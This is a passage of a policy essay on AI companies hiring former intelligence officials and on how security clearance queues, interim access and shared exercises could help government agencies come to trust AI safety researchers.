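Some former officials have more senior roles at AI companies. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, who used to run cybersecurity at the NSA. A company can hire such people within weeks, and they bring relationships built over decades that safety researchers lack.

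Their standing does not automatically pass to anyone else at the company. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Such colleagues would be more likely to check a safety researcher's access to a model than to introduce her to a CIA analyst.

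The hires could still help her indirectly. An agency is more likely to share a warning with a company it believes can protect the information. Board members and advisers could also tell officials which researchers to trust, as JASON's senior physicists did for younger colleagues in 1960. Luber, for example, would know whom to call at the NSA about a worrying result in cryptography. Nothing public shows whether he or anyone else has done this for a safety researcher.

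Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that such appointments may have limited benefit. The company appointed Cohen and Luber in 2025, and the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk the following year. Better counterintelligence could not have settled a disagreement about autonomous weapons and surveillance, and it may have had little to do with the company's quick return to favor at the White House that summer.

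Researchers at independent groups benefit even less from these appointments. A company's counterintelligence staff may treat an outside evaluator who asks for internal records as a risk. The hiring could also weaken the agencies, because officers who leave for companies take their contacts and experience with them. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a security firm, told Reuters that demand for such people exceeds supply.

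### Queues, interim access and shared work

Much of the wait for a clearance seems to be time in a queue, so officials could save an AI expert months by moving her to the front. Interim access could let her start work before the investigation is finished. The January 2025 memorandum eliminated the wait by omitting the checks.

Prioritizing a few dozen AI experts in a queue of more than 152,000 cases would delay other applicants very slightly. The delay would grow if every agency began to label its recruits urgent.

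Urgency speeds up shared work much less. A Detachment 201 officer who served the minimum for five years would spend 560 hours with the Army, as much as a full-time colleague does in 14 weeks. Officials can increase those hours by giving an expert more to do, as the bomb project did with its physicists. But they need more than an afternoon to learn how she behaves when there is little evidence or when a senior officer disagrees with her. If she warns them about next year's models, it may also take a year to confirm that she was right.

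Experts also need time to show that they can keep the government's secrets, and a six-month interim clearance gives them at most six months to do so. Their earlier careers can help a little. For example, METR's reviewers have handled AI companies' confidential records, and an official could ask those companies how the reviewers behaved.

Agencies can let their analysts get to know experts before they need their help. If an agency had invited Joan Petrie, the fictional researcher with an inactive clearance, to an exercise about a water utility in 2025, the analysts would have seen how she worked. When a real utility was attacked, one of them might have remembered her and called.
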